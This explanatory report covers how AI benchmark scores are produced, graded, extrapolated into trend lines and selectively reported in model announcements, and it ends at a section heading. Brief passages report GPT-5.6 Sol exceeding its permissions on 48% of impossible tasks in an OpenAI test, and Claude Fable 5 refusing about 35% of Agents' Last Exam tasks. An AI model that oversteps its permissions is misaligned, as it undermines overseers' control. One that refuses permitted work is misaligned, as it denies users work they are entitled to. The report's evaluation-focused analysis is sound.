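# Benchmark Scores in AI Model Announcements and the Limits of Forecasting from Them

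## What is a benchmark score, and what does a trend line through scores assume?

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare AI models. Most well-known benchmarks test large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tasks may be science questions, programming problems or competition mathematics, and the *score* is usually the percentage that the model got right. AI developers publish these scores when they announce a new model. Forecasters plot the scores against time and draw a line through them to estimate what later models will do.

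Getting from one model's answers to a forecast takes a fair number of steps, and most of them involve a choice.

### One question, from prompt to percentage

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong US high-school students. Its 30 problems from 2025 make a convenient benchmark because every answer is a whole number that a program can check. The first problem, reproduced in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, is to find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

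The benchmark stores this question as one line in a file, with fields for the question and the answer. In *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac*, Willison (2025) describes running the whole test on a laptop against gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The run took about three and a half hours. The software asked the model each of the 30 questions eight times, because a language model's output varies between attempts.

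Each prompt consisted of the question and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, a typesetting command that a program can easily find. In one logged attempt at the first question, the model worked out that b + 7 must divide 56, went through the divisors, found that b could be 21 or 49, and boxed their sum, 70. The grading program extracted the 70, matched it against the stored answer and awarded 1 point. A wrong answer gets 0, however good the reasoning before it. The model's score is its average over all 240 attempts. With its reasoning effort set to low, it got 109 right, for a score of 45.4%.

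Even here the grading needs some care. The competition's official answer is the three-digit string 070, while the file has 70, and the grading program has to treat the two as equal. One question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 percentage points. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. To handle differences in format, it uses a parser that turns each boxed answer into a mathematical expression and checks whether it is equivalent to the right one. A second language model judges the same answer, and a person checks it if the parser and the judge disagree. The score is the average of four attempts per question. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 95.0% on AIME 2025 under these rules, or 114 answers out of 120.

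Other benchmarks require more judgement in grading. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors built from expert-level questions across many subjects. Scale AI asks each model for a final answer and an estimate of its confidence, and uses another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, in the automatic grading. Balunovic and colleagues found automatic grading inadequate for competitions that demand a full proof, and had two human judges mark every solution.

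Evaluators call the full set of such decisions the *protocol*, and a score measures a model under a particular protocol. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), the protocol covers which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

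The score also depends on which questions are in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The 45.4% above is an exact record of 240 attempts at 30 questions, but it is a less certain estimate of how the model would do on competition mathematics at that level, because another 30 questions would have given a somewhat different number.

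### From scores to a trend line

A forecaster starts with many models' scores on one benchmark, along with their release dates, and usually keeps only those that set a record. These scores trace the *frontier*, the best result that any model had reached by a given date. On AIME 2025, in the results of Balunovic and colleagues, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) scored 11.7% and o1 (December 2024) scored 81.7%. DeepSeek-R1 followed a month later with 70.0%, which did not change the frontier. o4-mini raised it to 91.7% in April 2025, and GPT-5 raised it to 95.0% that August. Keeping only the records discards most of the data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled scores for 39 models, 30 of which had a result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Only seven of those 30 results were on the MMLU frontier.

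Next comes the choice of curve. A straight line adds the same number of points every year. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor every year, so that it doubles in a fixed time. An S-curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. Its most common form is the logistic curve,

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where s is the score at time t, L is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t₀ is the date at which it is halfway there, and k sets how steep it is. Long before t₀ a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential one. Long after t₀ it is nearly flat, which suits a benchmark close to saturation, the state in which the best models score too near the ceiling for the test to separate them.

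*Fitting* the curve means adjusting its parameters (here L, k and t₀) to make the gaps between the curve and the data points as small as possible, typically by minimising the sum of the squared gaps. *Extrapolation* means extending the fitted curve beyond the last data point and reading off a value.

Curves that fit the same past scores exactly can give very different forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, gives the best MMLU scores as about 44% in 2020 and a little over 86% in 2024. A straight line through 44 and 86 rises 10.5 points a year and reaches 107% in 2026, and an exponential through the same two points reaches 120%. Both forecasts are impossible because the maximum score is 100%. A logistic curve through the same points, with its ceiling at 94% as in Krakauer's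 fit, gives 92%.

More data points can help show which type of curve fits best. Krakauer fitted a straight line and two types of S-curve to the frontier scores on five benchmarks and compared them using AIC, a statistic that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 92% fit much better than the straight line, with an AIC of 16.7 against 29.6. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the straight line fit better than the logistic curve, at 36.0 against 43.5. On MMLU, all three curves were within 1.1 of one another, too close to favour any of them. On the programming test HumanEval, the best-fitting curve levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. Each fit uses only seven to ten points, so these rankings are provisional.

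### Linear and logarithmic axes

Percentages normally go on a *linear axis*, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 20 to 30 is as tall as the step from 80 to 90. Some quantities in AI grow too fast for this. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute, the total calculation used to build a model, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. For these quantities, forecasters prefer a *logarithmic axis*, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100.

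The table shows a quantity that grows fivefold every year, plotted on two charts of the same height. The linear chart runs from 0 to 625. The logarithmic chart runs from 1 to 625, since a logarithmic axis has no zero.

| Year | Value | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.16% | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 2 | 25 | 4% | 50% |
| 3 | 125 | 20% | 75% |
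| 4 | 625 | 100% | 100% |

On the linear chart, the first three values are close to zero, and nearly all the growth appears to happen in the final year. On the logarithmic chart, the same values form a straight line because they grow by the same multiple each year. Logarithmic charts appeal to forecasters mainly because they turn steady exponential growth into a line that anyone can extend with a ruler. A chart with a logarithmic vertical axis is a *log-y chart*. A *log-x chart* has a logarithmic horizontal axis, often showing compute or cost, so each equal step to the right multiplies that quantity by the same factor.

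### What the line assumes

Extending the line is only a sound forecast if five things hold.

1. **The test stays the same.** Forecasters who want a long series often have to join an old benchmark to its successor, and the join is itself an estimate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six systems on MMLU and on its harder replacement, MMLU-Pro. The gap between the two tests was roughly constant after certain mathematical transformations of the scores, but not in plain percentage points. A forecaster who simply adds a fixed number of points to bring the two series together would therefore get the join wrong. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system as well as about a curve.

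2. **The scores are comparable.** Every point on the chart should come from a protocol close enough to the others that differences between points are differences between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends the same scoring criteria and graders throughout. It allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find the best that each model can do. Balunovic and colleagues ran every model themselves under one procedure. Krakauer took most scores from the developers' own technical reports and model documentation, which is the usual way to get a series that goes back several years.

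3. **The curve has the right shape.** *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) sets an S-curve model against an exponential forecast by METR, a research group that tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. The S-curve model matched past data more closely. It also has more parameters, which makes a close match easier to get, and the paper grants that the comparison is not rigorous for that reason. The two forecasts run to the start of 2029, and data from the years before the curves separate cannot say much about which one to believe.

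4. **The causes of past progress continue.** A fitted curve contains dates and scores, and nothing about why the scores rose. Balunovic and colleagues found that models from before September 2024 scored under 10% on another 2025 competition, HMMT. Scores then jumped with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Whoever extends a line across that period is betting on further changes of similar size, or on steady gains from the last one. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and a poor one for tasks it cannot yet do at all, where there is no trend to extend.

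5. **The score tracks the ability of interest.** Few people care about the AIME for its own sake. They care about mathematical reasoning, or about whether a model could help an engineer. The technical term is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Sarma and colleagues, whose subject is general intelligence, call the relationship between that target and the available scores unclear.

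The five assumptions are independent of one another. A forecast of next year's MMLU score requires only the first four, while a forecast of when AI will do most office work requires all five and depends most on the fifth.

### Who draws these lines, and for what

Research groups produce most of these trend lines. Sarma and colleagues name METR and Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, training methods and benchmark results. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into an index that gives each model a single capability score. It reports that the frontier of this index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds a similar scale and extends its frontier trend three years, to October 2028, which gives a gain of 1.8 units,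 double the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The paper calls this a "naive forecast" and notes that it doesn't account for what drives the trend. Progress could slow, or AI systems could speed it up by contributing to AI research.

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work) use these trend lines along with expert surveys and prediction markets. Sarma and colleagues, who write mainly for the US government, advise officials to treat the resulting dates as scenarios to prepare for. They also suggest choosing in advance observable events that would trigger a change of plans. For example, officials who had planned for slow progress should revise their plans once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. A trend line gives a rough idea of how soon such an event might occur.

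Governments and companies also use the scores directly, without fitting a trend line. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice about draft guidance for evaluators, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports inform, and invites comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists. Developers use the scores partly to present their products. Balunovic and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft and xAI have all cited MathArena results when releasing models.

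## How do developers use benchmarks when they announce a model?

A release announcement usually contains a table or a few charts comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of its predecessor and some rivals. The developer chooses which of the hundreds of available benchmarks to include. Researchers used to look in peer-reviewed papers for the best result on a test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that announcements have largely replaced papers in this role, for researchers as well as the public. They recorded the contents of a year of announcements.

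### What developers highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues gathered 139 releases by 11 developers. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers chose these developers for their standing on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and their place among the notable models in Stanford's AI Index. For each release, they read the main announcement and recorded every benchmark in it by hand, finding at least one in 112 of the 139. They treated several sizes of one model as a single release in the analysis, and grouped variants of a benchmark under one name unless a variant worked in a fundamentally different way. This left 231 benchmarks.

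Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most highlighted benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth, a translated version of MMLU, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth, the HMMT mathematics competition, appeared in 16.0%.

Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by popularity, multiplying the number of developers that used a test by the number of releases that featured it and taking the square root. A test in 36 releases by one developer would get √36 = 6, while a test in 18 releases by eight developers would get √144 = 12. This stops a developer with dozens of releases from pushing its favourite to the top. AIME 2025 came first overall, followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. GPQA Diamond ranks first among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones.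 LiveCodeBench ranks first among models whose weights anyone can download but fourteenth among closed models.

The figures of 63.2% and 38.5% somewhat overstate how little the announcements have in common, because a test that one developer used once counts as much as AIME. More than a quarter of the benchmarks (28.1%) came out during 2025, and a test released in November had little time to be adopted. Announcements also often include rivals' scores, so a benchmark that only one developer highlights may still have scores for several developers' models. But even the most popular test was missing from more than half of the announcements, and a reader who compares two models using only their announcements will often find few tests in both.

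Developers also disagree about what the tests measure. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have put it under reasoning. xAI first labelled it "Coding" and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it as "text". The reasoning label is defensible, since hard programming problems require reasoning, but "Cost-efficient Intelligence" is harder to defend as a description of what a programming test measures.

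The popular tests of general knowledge have a similar problem. At least one of the five most popular appeared in 74.5% of announcements. Baack and colleagues found that these tests lean heavily towards science and mathematics. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology, and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics. Developers report GPQA as a measure of how capable a model is, but it was written for experiments on supervising AI systems whose answers most people cannot check.

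None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bary or for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Developers usually keep such results for *model cards*, the longer technical documents that accompany a release. Baack and colleagues left out model cards because they were studying how developers advertise to the general public, so their figures don't measure how much developers disclose overall. Their study also covered only one year, and one author assigned the benchmarks to categories while the other two reviewed the assignments.

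At least one developer has since moved a safety result into its announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, presents an in-house test of whether a model given an impossible task will exceed its permissions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Who writes the benchmarks

Industry's share of benchmark authors is growing. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of authors across all 231 benchmarks worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. The shift is larger among the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, where industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for those from 2025. Among the benchmarks that Chinese developers highlighted, it was 42.6% overall and 46.2% for those from 2025.

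This evidence is weaker than a time series. It compares old and new benchmarks within one year's announcements, and includes only the old ones that developers still cared about in 2025. An industry benchmark from 2021 that everyone had dropped by then is not in the data. The percentages are also of authors, not benchmarks, so a paper with hundreds of authors has a large effect on them.

Developers have the clearest conflict of interest when they report results on tests they created. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and 52.8% of these dated from 2025. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives the most prominent place to GDPval, a test of professional tasks that OpenAI wrote, and reports that the model outperformed industry professionals on it. A developer that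 writes a test chooses the tasks and knows the grading rules before anyone else. Yet rivals sometimes adopt such a test, which suggests that they think it measures something. Eleven months later, Anthropic's launch charts included GDPval-AA, an outside evaluator's version of GDPval.

Companies that build products on the models now write benchmarks too. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, makes the programming test FrontierCode, and the software company Zapier makes AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. These companies know what paying customers want done, which most academics do not. They also have commercial ties to the developers. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement includes a testimonial about how well the model works inside Devin.

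### Three announcements from November 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models within ten days of each other in November 2026.

Anthropic was first, announcing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) begins by reporting that the models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It gives scores later, in a section on performance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, identified the Remote Labor Index as the important gain in Anthropic's charts. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable on two other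 tests. 余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists the other models in the comparison and describes CVE Rediscovery, an internal Anthropic test on which Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5.

OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, for difficult projects, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the word fragments that models produce and customers pay for. OpenAI therefore gives a cost alongside most of the scores. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at a twentieth of the cost. It also beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points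 at less than a third of the cost.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) gives most of its results as leaderboard positions, including first place on AutomationBench with 56.3%.

The table gives the results that stood out in the launch texts and early coverage.

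| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase, Remote Labor Index, RoboDojo, FrontierCode; CVE Rediscovery for Mythos 5.2 | Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Vals Science Index, FrontierCode 2.0, LifeVal, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, AutomationBench, Legal Research Bench, Tax Agent Bench, Vals Index, Agent Arena Index |
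| Models in the comparison | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | Other ranked models; Gemini 4 Carbon for cost |
| Conditions | On RoboDojo, a robotics test, the comparison with frontier models covers those on the same scaffold | Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks | The overall score and the cost saving come from different settings |

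Among these results, Anthropic and OpenAI share only FrontierCode, and Google shares no test with either. The full benchmark tables are longer, so they may overlap more. If earlier releases are included, all three developers have reported results on AutomationBench. OpenAI charted it for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Vellum quotes a score of 31.4% from Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. Comparing that score with Neon's 56.3% means comparing models from different months, possibly tested under different settings. AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, which were popular the previous year, are absent from the table. AIME 2025 left little room to measure further progress by then. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* reports a score of 100% in OpenAI's table from December 2025.

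The choice of rival and benchmark matters as much as the score. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's new model led Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, by 5.5 points and OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra by 5.2. These margins imply that GPT-6 Astra was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, so OpenAI highlighted a test on which it had been about level with its rival before the new release. Rivals also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's comparison used GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released a successor to that model eight days later.

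The conditions in the notes can change what a comparison means. Fable's safeguards sometimes pass a task to a weaker fallback model, and OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam excludes nine such tasks, so the two models' averages cover slightly different sets of tasks. On AutomationBench, according to Vellum, Anthropic had instead given the older Fable 5 a zero wherever its safeguards intervened. If safeguards interrupt a model on 20 of 100 tasks and it solves 40 of the other 80, it scores 50% when the evaluator drops the interrupted tasks and 40% when they count as failures.

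OpenAI's cost comparison needs similar care because the number of tokens a model uses depends on its effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same list price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a twentyfold difference in cost must come almost entirely from how many tokens each model used. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's published FrontierCode results at two settings. The model scored 45.7% for $44.70 per task at "max", the highest setting, and 49.1% for $14.19 per task at "xhigh", one step down, so a rival could truthfully quote either cost.

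Google's announcement also mixes results from different settings. Neon scored 61 points and placed third on the Artificial Analysis index at the "xhigh" setting, but the 32% saving over Gemini 4 Carbon applies at the default setting, "high". A customer may not get both the score and the saving at the same setting.

### Buyers, researchers, investors and the press

Buyers use scores to narrow down the options before running their own trials. Based on the FrontierCode figures, Aleinikov, a cloud engineer, advises starting Fable 5.2 at high effort and not assuming that more expensive thinking gives better code. The most useful numbers for this purpose often come from outside the announcement. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models. It also reports that the model takes 44 minutes per task and costs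 $26.54, more than any other model it priced. Scores can fail to reflect problems that buyers notice at once. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and tasks that the model abandoned too soon, despite its impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

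Researchers use developers' scores as data, as Krakauer did. Benchmark turnover is a particular problem for anyone fitting a trend line. In Baack and colleagues' data, 71.9% of the benchmarks were at most about three years old. Benchmark makers also use scores to decide when to write harder questions. Artificial Analysis began adding more difficult tasks after GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on its robotics test.

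Developers' announcements give journalists a short claim they can print the same day. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". Tom's Hardware's *Claude Fable 5 brings Mythos to the masses* quoted the phrase in its headline. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) dropped the word "nearly" and reported that the model outscored those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind "on all benchmarks, per Anthropic". Both outlets made the source of the claim clear, as did *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), which reported the 5.2-point gain "according to OpenAI". From the attribution, readers learn who made the claim but not which tests the developer left out.

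The effect on investors is harder to document. Scores give investors a regular sign of which developer is ahead, and business coverage treats the scores that way. Fortune (2025) presented GPT-5.2 and its results as OpenAI's response to pressure from Google and Anthropic. 余 describes Fable 5.2 as strengthening Anthropic's leading position before a stock market listing, and reports the scores alongside third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Neither article shows that any investor acted on a benchmark result.

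### Measurement or marketing?

Developers have good reasons to announce models this way. Producing a score takes far fewer resources than alternatives such as a months-long trial in a company. Willison ran the AIME on a laptop in an afternoon, although testing a frontier model on long tasks takes far more. A score on a public benchmark also commits the developer to a claim that others can check, unlike a phrase such as "our most capable model."

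Common benchmarks let outsiders check developers' claims with numbers, sometimes on the day of the announcement. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published by Artificial Analysis on launch day, gave it 61 points on the company's general index, the same as its predecessor and 5 fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's index supported OpenAI's claim. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering, so which model was "most intelligent" depended on the mix of tests.

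Evaluators also ranked the November models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it poor at software engineering.

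Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's results on its internal vulnerability test by rerunning it, and the same is true of OpenAI's test of exceeded permissions unless OpenAI releases it. Public benchmarks can also have problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, and that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the foundation's secret questions.

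Baack and colleagues are much more critical of the practice. They argue that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standardised measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for a story of progress that serves the developer's market position. They point to the scattered choice of tests, the changing labels and the growing number of benchmarks that developers write for themselves. They also note that several popular tests are meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, so a high score suggests that the model could soon replace human workers. Criticism of a test seems to matter little, since more than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after a published review had found errors in its answers.

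This evidence shows that developers have a lot of freedom in what they present, but not that the scores are wrong. Baack and colleagues did not rerun any tests. Some of the variety has innocent causes, since developers sell different products, old tests stop separating the best models, and a new skill such as operating a computer needs a new test. Developers also publish results in which their models don't come first. Google advertised one third place and two second places for Neon. Anthropic's charts showed Fable 5.2 losing to the cheaper Opus 5.5, though this did Anthropic little harm because it makes both models.

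Even so, their main point holds for forecasters. A developer can report an accurate score because it flatters the model, and the later section on selective reporting covers how large this effect can be. Forecasters do better with one outside evaluator that runs every model on the same tests, provided they check which version of the tests each score comes from. For example, GPT-6 Astra had 61 points on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026 and about 57 in November.

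## How much can a score change when the model does not?

An evaluator can change a model's score by changing only the test protocol. Most protocol changes make little difference on short multiple-choice tests, but on tests where the model uses tools over many steps, they can change the score more than switching between two leading models would.

### The settings and their effects

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the steps of a test from prompt to grade and estimates how much several settings affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examines the effect of the computer on which the model works. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the range of scores across hosting companies from Epoch AI's chart. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older case in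 which two test programs gave the same Meta model very different scores.

| Setting | Benchmark | Model | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | GPT-5 | Up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
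| Programming interface | SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI models | Up to 3 points | Epoch AI |
| Programming interface | tau-bench (customer service) | MiniMax model | 23 points | Epoch AI |
| Hosting company | GPQA Diamond | GLM-4.6 | About 80% to below 40% | The Decoder |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Claude model | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Memory | SWE-bench | Claude model | 1.54 points | Anthropic |
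| Test software | MMLU | LLaMA 65B | 48.8 or 63.7 | Batzner and colleagues |

Four popular test programs each word the GPQA prompt differently, and their default settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, range from 0 to 1. The Decoder presents the 74% to 80% spread in scores as an effect of these choices, but Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated a single configuration. Prompt wording seems to matter little for modern reasoning models on simple tests.

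The *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, matters much more. One scaffold may let the model search a codebase and edit files easily, while another gives it only a command line. To compare models, evaluators usually run them all in the same simple scaffold. To find the best a model can do, they need to use a leading product such as Claude Code, and the score is then partly due to the product.

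The hosting company affects scores mainly for models whose weights anyone can download, because many companies rent out access to the same model. Some of the companies Epoch AI tested returned empty or truncated answers, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong, a rule it doesn't use for its published scores. The lowest results for GLM-4.6 therefore reflect faulty delivery more than the model itself. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem because demand for independent scores is highest just after a release.

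Anthropic's experiment shows how a technical setting can change what a test measures. Its engineers ran one Claude model on the same tasks at six levels of computing resources. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes, and any change in the score was within the noise. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points. The model could now use approaches that had been too demanding, such as installing large software packages. The engineers advise being sceptical of leads under 3 points on such tests unless the configurations match.

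Changing the grader can also change a score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that the company replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini as the grader for MultiChallenge, a conversation test, because GPT-4o often graded answers incorrectly. GPT-5 scored 69.6% with the new grader, so it would not be fair to compare that result with a rival's score from the old grader.

Tools and extra inference compute can raise a model's score, and users can often buy both. On Humanity's Last Exam, according to Scientific American, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents together, scored 44.4%. The gain is smaller where the score is already high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 pro, which thinks for longer, scored 88.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 85.7% for standard GPT-5. The same announcement warns against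 directly comparing AIME scores obtained with tools to those obtained without them.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that every available model scored below 2%. o3 got over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings" (a lot of inference compute). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's result.

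Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap may have arisen because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more inference compute, or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the preview on its own reasoning benchmark, described the released o3 as a different model, tuned for chat and product use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation found the released model did significantly worse than the preview on that benchmark.

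So settings alone can't explain the fall from 25% to 10%. The smaller o3-mini is a better guide to the effect of the set-up. At high reasoning effort, it scored 32% in OpenAI's set-up and 11% in Epoch AI's, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI later published a third score for o3 itself, 15.8% with a Python tool, in its table for the GPT-5 launch. A forecaster could find published scores for "o3 on FrontierMath" of about 10%, 15.8% and over 25%, all accurate for some combination of model version and settings.

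OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, as Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported in January. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it and received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI then began finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders could not rule it out from the announced score.

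Even Epoch AI's own score depended on an answer key with many mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking stayed broadly the same. The errors had therefore distorted estimates of how much mathematics AI could do more than they had distorted comparisons between models.

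### Grok 3 and the 64 votes

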